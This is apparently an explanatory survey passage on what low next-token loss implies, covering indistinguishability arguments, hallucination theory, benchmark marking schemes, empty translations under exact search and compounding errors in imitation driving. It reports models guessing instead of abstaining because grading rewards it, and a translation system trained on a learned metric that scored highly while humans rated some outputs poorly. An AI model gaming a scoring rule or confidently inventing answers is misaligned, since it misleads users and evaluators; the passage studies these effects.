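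At 0.01 nats per token, the ideal judge needs about 450 tokens. Human judges cannot calculate these probabilities, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume they learn from each token more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant factor. A judge 50 times slower would need about 22,500 tokens. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the argument, puts a typical scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, so this judge would have to read about four papers. On this argument, a model that close to the floor could write papers about as well as scientists do.

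The factor of 50 is a guess based on an internal Epoch AI poll, which had a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Liu made a rough estimate from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Dividing Liu's 0.14 nats for GPT-4 by this range gives a slowdown of about 5 to 14. The estimate is weak because the game used several bots. With a factor of 10, however, the judge would need only 4,500 tokens, which is less than the length of one paper.

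The forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed the paper for Epoch in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). He calls the approach elegant but doubts some of its assumptions. He points out that judges who knew they were slow could learn to update faster, and thinks it more likely that people sometimes update in the wrong direction. He also wonders whether the mathematics, which treats language as a process with stable statistics, suits texts that report new discoveries.

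Whether indistinguishability implies competence also depends on what the judge can check, because an invented laboratory result can read exactly like a real one. For a scientific paper, "any tools" would have to include repeating the experiment, which is very different from reading four papers closely.

### Why a low loss can go with bad output

A more basic difficulty is that the loss measures the KL divergence in only one direction. Training reduces KL(P‖Q), which is an average over human text. A judge who reads the model's output gathers evidence at the rate KL(Q‖P), which is an average over the model's text and can be very large even when KL(P‖Q) is small. Liu distinguishes the two and treats them as equal only when the model is already close to human.

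*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an example about images, credited to earlier work by van den Oord and Joni Dambre, that applies equally to text. Suppose a model writes a perfect human document 1% of the time and a string of random tokens the other 99%. It still gives every human document at least a hundredth of its true probability. Its loss for a whole document is therefore at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, above the lowest possible loss, however long the document is.

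For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token. At that rate, the formula suggests that an ideal judge would need nearly 1,000 tokens to recognise the model, although 99 times out of 100 anybody would recognise it within a few words.

Theis and colleagues add that such a model can still be useful. If a user supplies the beginning of a real document, the random component is very unlikely to have produced it, so the model continues almost entirely from its good component. With 50,000 possible tokens, the random component has a log loss of 10.8 nats per token, compared with about 1.7 for the good component on real text. A typical token of real text therefore raises the odds on the good component from 1:99 to about 90:1.

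But a small change to the example removes this protection. Suppose the model has a 1% chance before every token of switching to random tokens for the rest of the document. A human document of n tokens keeps at least 0.99^n of the probability it had before the change, so the loss is at most about 0.01 nats per token above the floor. This is the same 0.01 that led to the estimate of 22,500 tokens, but the output now turns into noise after about 100 tokens on average, even if the prompt was flawless. Sempere raised a milder version of this problem, in which a model is nearly always convincing but has rare, obvious tells.

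Real language models need not fail in this way, and the example doesn't show that they do. It shows that Barnett and Besiroglu's estimate requires an extra assumption about how a model's errors are distributed. (Once a model has written something no person would write, it must also continue from text unlike its training data, a problem that matters more for programs that copy human drivers.)

The difficulty disappears at the exact optimum, because if KL(P‖Q) is zero, the two distributions are the same and the divergence is zero in both directions. Near the optimum, Pinsker's inequality limits the difficulty. If the loss on a whole document is d nats above the floor, the probability of any kind of output, such as noise, differs between the model and human text by at most √(d/2). For the model that writes noise 99% of the time, d can be as high as 4.61, so the limit is above 1 and has no effect.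 For d = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points.

Over 1,000 tokens, d = 0.02 is 0.00002 nats per token, or one seven-thousandth of the gap Liu calculated for GPT-4. Nobody knows the entropy of text nearly that precisely, so nobody could confirm from the loss alone that a model had come that close to it.

### People and models at the same game

Barnett and Besiroglu's standard is the floor, which is much stricter than matching the loss a person would get by guessing the next word. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how well people do in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. On a website they built, players guessed each token of a passage from the web before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same kind of text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many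 parameters as GPT-3, beat every player.

Practice seemed to make little difference, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses each did no better than average. The way the text was split into tokens accounts for part of the models' lead, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Log loss is a different measure from the share of correct guesses, and measuring it directly would require a person to give a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. A second experiment therefore estimated it indirectly. The website showed 54 people a passage with two possible next tokens, one real and one proposed by a small language model, and asked how likely one of them was to be the real one. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that people gave the real token. By this measure too, people did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large.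 The method probably underestimates the human loss, so the true gap is probably larger.

In 2022, these models were better than people at their training objective, predicting the next token, but still generally worse at answering questions and writing programs. Averaging the loss over all tokens helps explain this. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens contains a calculation whose answer is a single token. Raising the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90% lowers the total loss on the document by log 90, or 4.5 nats. Predicting the style and common phrases slightly better, by 0.01 nats on each token, lowers it by 10 nats. A model can therefore get a good average loss by estimating very accurately how often words occur, even if it is poor at predicting the few tokens that require thought.

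This is consistent with the claim about the optimum, because a model at the optimum must also get the few hard tokens right. But it means that achieving a lower loss than human players shows little about a model's other abilities.

By 2026, models had caught up on many of the tasks too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, mention that one recent benchmark was created because the best models had become nearly perfect on many mainstream ones. But these models had also been trained on other objectives in later stages, so their scores do not show how well they would have done with next-token prediction alone.

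### When prediction demands more than writing did

The exact optimum would be superhuman in some respects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could start with the primes and multiply them. A model reads the product first, so it has to factor it to predict what follows, and no known method can do that in reasonable time if the primes are large enough. Similarly, a model has to predict a scientific paper's results from its introduction, while the scientists wrote the results section after running the experiment.

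The loss can therefore reward predictions that no human could make. But lists of large numbers with their prime factors contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so training is unlikely to find a way of factoring such numbers. A model's writing also does not always show what the model can predict. If people on a forum usually answer a hard question with a wrong guess, a model that minimises the loss will give wrong guesses at the same rate when it continues the forum's text, even if it could predict the right answer in a textbook.

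A network trained to predict human chess moves can play better than the people whose games it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues trained networks only on games by players below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and those trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

To do this, the program had to choose the move that the network rated most probable nearly every time. The players make different mistakes, so the best move can be the most common one even when many players miss it. An image model can be more accurate than its training labels for the same reason, if the errors in the labels are scattered. Sampling moves from the distribution that minimises the loss would only reproduce the players' average performance.

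This partly answers the earlier worry that a model trained on amateur games would learn to blunder. But it fails wherever most players make the same mistake, and the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass their sources in the same way. It is also harder to apply to long texts, where the most probable output can be very bad, as has happened in machine translation.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

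Many mistakes are common in human text because many people share them. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested how such mistakes affect language models in *TruthfulQA* (2022), using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, and a human on 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, although they predict text better.

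This is what we would expect from the decomposition. If 70% of the documents that discuss a question repeat the myth, an optimal model repeats it 70% of the time, and a model closer to the optimum would approach that rate. If the prompt reads like a medical textbook, however, the same optimal model would repeat the myth only as often as medical textbooks do.

The trend towards less truthful answers did not last. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) shows that after pretraining alone, GPT-4 did only slightly better on these questions than its predecessor, but it improved a great deal after further training on human feedback. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also say in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the later stages of training reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. So the models stopped repeating many human falsehoods mainly because engineers added another objective.

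*TruthfulQA* includes many questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the 58% is weak evidence of performance on ordinary questions. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported that a few simple rules could pick the right answer in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without using the question. High scores on that version may therefore be poor evidence of truthfulness.

### Why a well-fitted model invents facts

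Language models also produce falsehoods that nobody has ever written, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Bad training data is only part of the cause of hallucination. If the text contained nothing false, the model with the lowest possible loss would never hallucinate, because it would match the text exactly and give every false statement probability zero. But to do this, a model would have to contain every birthday that any document might mention, including those missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that fits the text well without this information has to make errors.

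Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and sort it by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes, then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − |V|/|E| − δ.

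The miscalibration δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the text. Training on log loss tends to make δ small, because if that total were too high or too low, scaling all these probabilities up or down together would lower the loss. Once training has reached a minimum, such scaling should lower the loss very little.

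To see how the bound arises, suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the text concern people who never appear in the training data. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements about such people. For each person, one date is true and 364 are false, and the model cannot tell which is which, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false dates.

Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of unmentioned facts with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear just once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of them wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some smaller terms, so with 100 million training examples it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%, minus δ. Capitals of countries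 appear many times, so the bound for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

Log loss discourages a model from writing "I don't know" wherever the document states the fact. If the model doesn't know which of 365 dates is correct and spreads its probability evenly over them, its loss on the true date is log 365, or 5.9 nats. If it instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, its loss is 10.5 nats. Fitting human text better therefore makes the model guess more, although people who ask it questions would usually prefer it to admit ignorance.

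Some errors have other causes. Older models predicted each word from only the previous two, so after "out of" they had no information for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and more data would not have helped. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it processes tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek's R1 model, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. References to academic papers are harder for the theory to explain. Most papers appear in several places, so the bound should be low, yet invented references have been a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks store such facts less reliably than a database would. These errors don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but the bound doesn't explain them.

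The theory has some independent support. Miao and Kearns tested the relation between hallucinations, calibration and facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues describe those results, published in 2026, as largely corroborating the theory.

Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered using a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would have to be badly calibrated as a predictor of human text, so its log loss would be some way above the minimum.

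### How marking schemes reward guessing

Later training partly teaches models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist because most benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for an answer containing errors.

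Two OpenAI models show the effect on *SimpleQA*, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

To correct this, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. Examiners have long used such penalties, and the paper's addition is to tell the model what they are. Let t be the confidence above which the model ought to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose answer is right with probability c then expects

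c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) With 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it pays. With 70% confidence it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model does better to abstain.

Under this loss, the best response depends on whether the model's confidence is above 75%. The response doesn't reveal the exact confidence, but asking the same question with several values of t would narrow the range. This also avoids the obstacle to measuring a model's uncertainty about its own probabilities, because the model only has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

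In February 2026, the researchers tested the idea on four leading models. To reduce hallucinations, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table compares the models with and without this check, first on plain accuracy and then on average score when the question states a 1-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and check |
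|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Developers would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they used the stated penalty. The models were also overconfident. Without the check, every model scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

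Stating the scoring rules can also change accuracy. When the questions specified no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% of them correctly, slightly ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower before because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

These results show that a different marking scheme would favour a different method, but not that right-or-wrong benchmarks caused the hallucinations, since the researchers did not train models under both schemes and compare them. Their finding that the method helps even when errors carry no penalty is also weaker than it sounds, because for that case they replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

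Existing models differ greatly in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA" for any species they could not identify. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, a small model, to 92%. The much larger GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-5-nano. The wide range supports the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. But a model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score on this test, so the results need to be read alongside a test of factual knowledge.

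Searching the web can fill some gaps in a model's knowledge, but when a search fails, right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing. Users also don't normally state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, and that users seldom indicate in the prompt how much an error would matter. A benchmark could leave the penalty unstated and test whether the model infers it correctly from the context, but its designers would first have to agree on how bad each error is.

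## Machine translation: when the highest-scoring output is empty

A chess program that always chose the move its network rated most probable played better than the people it had learned from. Researchers applied the same rule to whole sentences in machine translation. Unusually, they computed exactly which translation an already trained model rated most probable. For more than half of the test sentences, that translation contained no words.

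### How a model scores a sentence

A translation model learns from sentences paired with human translations. It trains on the log loss, like a language model, but also receives the original sentence x. A special token marks the end of each translation. The score of a translation y is the logarithm of its probability, P(y | x), which is a sum of one negative term per token, so each extra token lowers the score. The empty translation has only one term, the log probability of producing the end token immediately.

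With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can score them all. Most translation programs use an approximation called beam search. With a beam of 10, the program keeps the ten most probable first tokens, tries every possible next token after each, keeps the ten best partial translations, and repeats until the best of them is complete. Beam search with a beam of one is called greedy search. Both can miss the most probable translation because they drop any translation that starts with tokens that look unlikely.

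Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly for a model's most probable translation. Their program starts with beam search's translation as the best so far. It then builds other translations token by token and abandons each one as soon as its score falls below the best score, since adding tokens can only lower its score. Whenever the program completes a better translation, that one becomes the best so far. The best translation at the end is certain to be the most probable one.

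They ran this on 2,169 English sentences from the 2015 test set of WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. BLEU, in the table below, measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A search error is a sentence for which the program missed the most probable German translation.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
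|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Good translations therefore depended on the search failing to find the highest-scoring output. Widening the beam to 100 reduced the search errors only slightly, to 53.6%, and BLEU fell because the translations became too short. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was nearly always empty. A larger and carefully tuned model still scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences.

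Forbidding empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the original's length, many of the most probable ones were only a little longer than that. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, slightly better than the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. They could test this only on the 48% of sentences for which the slower exact search finished. The model's probabilities therefore seem to be a reasonable guide among translations of the same length, and misleading mainly when the lengths differ.

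### Why the empty translation wins

A model that minimised the expected log loss over human translations would reproduce their distribution. Translators don't submit empty translations, so the model would give the empty output zero probability. Something in training must have kept real models from reaching that minimum.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, identified two causes. The first is label smoothing, a common technique for curbing overconfidence. Engineers train the model to give the correct token a probability of 90% rather than 100%, and spread the other 10% over the rest of the vocabulary. This lowers a long translation's score at every token, but lowers the empty translation's score only once, because it has only one token.

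In their German-English model, label smoothing lowered the average log probability of a correct token from −0.40 to −0.51. A correct translation of 20 tokens therefore scores about −8.0 without smoothing, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, it scores about −10.2 (a probability of 1 in 27,000), lower than the empty translation's −9.41 (1 in 12,000).

Label smoothing is only part of the explanation. Without it, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 43.0%, since a correct translation of 23 tokens still scores about −9.2 and loses. (These figures come from a very wide beam of 512 on 200 sentences, not from exact search.)

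The second cause is that every sentence ends with the same token, whatever its length. The model learns to make this token likely wherever a sentence might stop, and so it also gives the token some probability at the first position, where no training example stopped. When Shi and colleagues used a different end token for each sentence length, empty translations fell to 2.5%, but translations were still about a quarter shorter than the human ones.

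The most probable output is empty much less often in word inflection, where a model receives a word such as the German *Bruder* ("brother") with the instruction "genitive plural" and must produce *Brüder*. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) used exact search in 90 languages. The most probable output was never empty with a transformer, the kind of network Stahlberg and Byrne used, and was empty 2.03% of the time with a second type of model. Exact search was also as accurate as beam search, at 90.37%.

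One possible reason is that an inflected word nearly always has one correct form, while a sentence has many correct translations that share the probability. The transformer's average log probabilities, which correspond to about 54% for the best inflection and 1 in 700 for the empty string, fit this explanation. The empty string is more probable here than in German-English translation, but it scores lower than the right answer because the right answer doesn't share its probability with dozens of equally good ones. Inflected words are also short, which must help.

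Forster and colleagues suggest a lack of data as another explanation. For Zarma, a language with only 56 training examples, the second type of model gave its highest score to the empty string 81% of the time. They say they cannot tell from their results which of the two explanations is correct.

### The best output of a perfect model

Better training could remove the empty translations, but the most probable output can be unrepresentative even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with probability 0.6^100, or about 6.5 in 10^23. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 8%. About 97% of 100-toss sequences generated with the correct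 probabilities would have between 50 and 70 heads.

The same can happen with sentences. Suppose 4% of translators leave out an awkward sentence, and the other 96% translate it in 96 different but equally good ways. A model that matched these translators perfectly would give each good translation a probability of 1% and the omission 4%, so the omission would be its most probable output. Sampling at random from the same model would produce a good translation 96% of the time.

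The usual remedy is to choose the output with the best expected quality, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Let q(h, y) be the quality of a candidate h if y is taken as the correct translation. The program looks for the h that maximises

the sum over y of P(y | x) · q(h, y).

The program can't sum over every possible translation y, so it samples translations from the model and compares each candidate with the sample. In the example, let q be 1 for identical translations, 0.7 for two different good ones, and 0 for a good one and an omission. The omission then has an expected quality of 0.04, and each good translation has 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.675, so the program picks a good one.

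The result depends on q. If q is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the expected quality of an output is just its probability, and the omission again scores highest. For the coin, if q is the share of tosses on which two sequences agree, all heads is the best choice, because it matches 60% of tosses on average, while a sequence with 60 heads matches only 52%. All heads is therefore a good answer for someone who wants to guess as many tosses as possible, but it is not a realistic run.

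### When the quality measure becomes the target

For translation, q has to be a metric a computer can calculate. Some metrics, like BLEU, count overlaps with a reference translation. Newer ones are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Engineers can use a metric to choose among finished translations or to train the model. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to maximise expected BLEU eliminates the length problem.

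But a metric is also a proxy, and a system that maximises it may produce translations that the metric scores too highly. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use minimum Bayes risk decoding or similar methods. The human ratings came a few months later, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, was trained with a learned metric and a language model's ratings as its reward. It came first on the automatic metrics in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. The table gives the human ratings, out of 100, for five of those 15 pairs.

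| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |

Training on metrics may well have inflated Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic scores, as Kocmi and colleagues suggest, but the system was still rated above the human translation in seven of the 15 language pairs that had one. The metrics' most serious error was on Egyptian Arabic, where systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. Metrics that don't take the requested language as an input would probably not detect this.

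*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports a related weakness in learned metrics, which treated a translation in the wrong language as nearly correct when it replaced the reference translation. The same risk arises wherever engineers train on a model of human ratings, and researchers have measured it most closely in chatbots.

### Machines against human translators

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual raters had scored single sentences, and their scores for the system and for professional translators did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

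Two re-evaluations that year narrowed the claim. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that some of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On sentences originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. They also found that professional translators were better than non-experts at telling human and machine translations apart. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators judge whole articles as well as single sentences. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when judging whole articles, which reveal errors such as inconsistent terms.

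WMT's 2025 evaluation avoided these problems by using professional annotators, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language. It also used difficult texts where there were enough to choose from. Even so, the human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs with a human translation. In the other nine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average rating than the human translation. One of the nine was English into Maasai, where both scored below 10 out of 100, so Gemini's higher rating there means little.

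The change had been under way for a few years. Kim and colleagues looked at the WMT evaluations in which experts mark and classify each error, and found that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

These comparisons use the translations that WMT commissioned, which are a weaker standard than the best human translation. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals wrote them, but without the checking that a published novel or a sworn translation would get. Kim and colleagues report that annotators found errors in between 19% and 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair. The annotators also made mistakes, and in English-Serbian some marked whole passages as wrong only because they were in the Latin alphabet. A researcher with translation experience therefore re-examined 40 documents and concluded that the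 official ratings might have undervalued the human translation. The human translation had slightly more exceptionally idiomatic passages than Gemini's, but Gemini's was still clearly better overall.

A translation's score can depend as much on the judge as on the translator. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from the reference and favour literal machine ones. Automatic judges may have a similar bias. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), one such judge gave human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3, and machine translations corrected by people 1.3. The paper suggests that the judge may reward polish or tolerate text that stays close to the structure of the original, and says that only human ratings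 could settle which. References are changing too. Those for WMT's 2026 evaluation are machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026).

Systems that do well on average still make mistakes that a competent translator would avoid. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs in 109 languages for which a human translation passes a set of specific checks and at least eight of ten machine translations fail. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although people who hold a men's record are men. Contributors chose these inputs because machines fail on them, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often machines fail on ordinary text. But one serious error in a contract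 or a medical leaflet can matter more than many well-translated sentences, and it has little effect on an average rating.

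## Learning to drive by copying human drivers

A program that learns to drive by copying people may not reach human level, even though human driving is its target. In the usual method, behaviour cloning, engineers record a car's sensor readings and what the human driver does with the wheel and pedals at each moment, then train a network to predict the driver's action from the readings. The loss is easy to compute, as it is in translation. But a driving mistake changes what the car meets next, whereas a mistake in translating one document doesn't affect the next document.

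### What a perfect copy can do

Suppose the program sees everything the driver sees and, in every situation the driver meets, chooses each action with the same probability as the driver. If both start a journey in the same circumstances, their first actions have the same probabilities, so the situations they face next do too, and so on to the end of the journey. The program therefore has the same chance as the driver of arriving on time, getting lost or crashing.

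Nobody has to define good driving for this argument to work. It also doesn't matter what the program would do in situations that the driver never meets, because the program never meets them either. The guarantee covers only the level of the recorded drivers, on the kinds of road where they drove. (An imitator can sometimes surpass its sources, as the chess networks did, but nothing here promises that.)

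### How small errors grow

In practice, a program that copies a human driver makes mistakes, and a mistake can put the car somewhere the driver never took it. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the program has to steer it back, but good drivers seldom drift that far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The program is then more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

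Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a journey, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step off the road. Let ε be the program's average error rate per step in the situations that the driver meets. The chance of at least one mistake on a journey is then at most Tε. Until the first mistake, the program is exactly where the driver would have been. From then on there is no guarantee, and it could pay the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Hence

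extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the limit is 10 units. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the limit would be Tε, or 0.1.

Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions. Suppose the program errs only on the first step, where it is wrong 10% of the time, and never recovers. Its average error rate over the 100 steps is 0.001, and its expected extra cost is 10% of 100, or exactly 10. If the average error rate is the same but a mistake is equally likely at every step, and the program still never recovers, the expected extra cost is about 4.9.

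### Letting the program make its own mistakes

One remedy is to collect data where the program goes wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents one version, called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program first trains on an expert's journeys. It then drives by itself, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. Engineers add these answers to the data, retrain the program on all of it, and repeat the process.

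The aim is a low error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches. Let ε now stand for that rate, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most uTε. This bound comes from having the expert take over one step before the end of the journey, then two steps before, and so on back to the start. Each change replaces one of the program's actions with the expert's, which lowers the total cost by at most u, and only if the two actions differ.

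In the example, if a wrong action adds one unit to the total penalty (u = 1), the limit is 0.1. If it adds five units because recovery takes five steps, the limit is 0.5. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn can send the car over the edge, u could be close to 100, and the limit is again about 10. After enough rounds, DAgger has a guarantee of this kind, apart from a term that does not grow with T, but only if some available policy can copy the expert well in all the situations collected.

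Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.* It is harder to use on real roads, because the expert has to show what to do in situations that the program caused. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained program reaches.

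### When the log loss avoids the penalty

The quadratic bound is derived from an error rate per step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) credits Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that, when actions are discrete, changing the loss to the log loss, summed over whole journeys, may be enough to remove the harmful dependence on the number of steps.

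For one journey, this total is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program would take every action the expert took. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and let d be the average total. The program then follows the expert for a whole journey with probability at least e^(−d), so its chance of ever acting differently is at most d, and its extra cost is at most dT.

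This is an improvement only if d stays small on long journeys, which depends on how much data the program needs. Suppose the program chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. If a candidate departs from the expert on at least 1% of journeys, the chance that it matches 2,000 recorded journeys in full is at most 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion. The chance that any of the million candidates departs that often and still matches every recording is at most about 0.2%. A policy that fits all 2,000 recordings will therefore almost certainly depart from the expert on fewer than 1% of journeys, whether a journey has 100 steps or 10,000. The limit on the extra cost is then 0.01 × T, which grows in proportion to the number of steps and not with its square.

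The argument requires the expert's policy to be one the learner can choose. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert's policy and so may be unable to stay on the expert's path. The argument also requires that a program can match the expert's actions exactly, which it cannot do with a steering angle.

With continuous actions, the errors can grow much faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that seem harmless. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent this. For example, if every step enlarges a deviation by 10%, an error of one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. The paper also shows that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are sufficiently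 spread out, so recordings of a driver who wanders a little and corrects may be more useful than recordings of perfect driving. In its simulations, having the program carry out several actions before taking a new observation also helped.

### Instructions the program cannot hear

Even an exact copy can fail if the driver had information that the program lacks. Suppose a passenger tells the driver to turn left at half the junctions and right at the other half, and the car records no sound. In the recordings, the driver turns left half the time at junctions that look identical, so the model with the lowest log loss gives each turn a probability of 50%. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, it turns the wrong way at half the junctions on average. Its chance of following ten instructions in a row is 1 in 1,024.

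More recordings would not help, because the loss is already as low as it can go. Using squared error on the steering angle would be even worse, because the best prediction would then be the average of left and right, which would send the car straight ahead into whatever is opposite the junction.

The model that turns at random turns left and right as often as the driver did, so an onlooker who couldn't hear the passenger would see nothing wrong with it.

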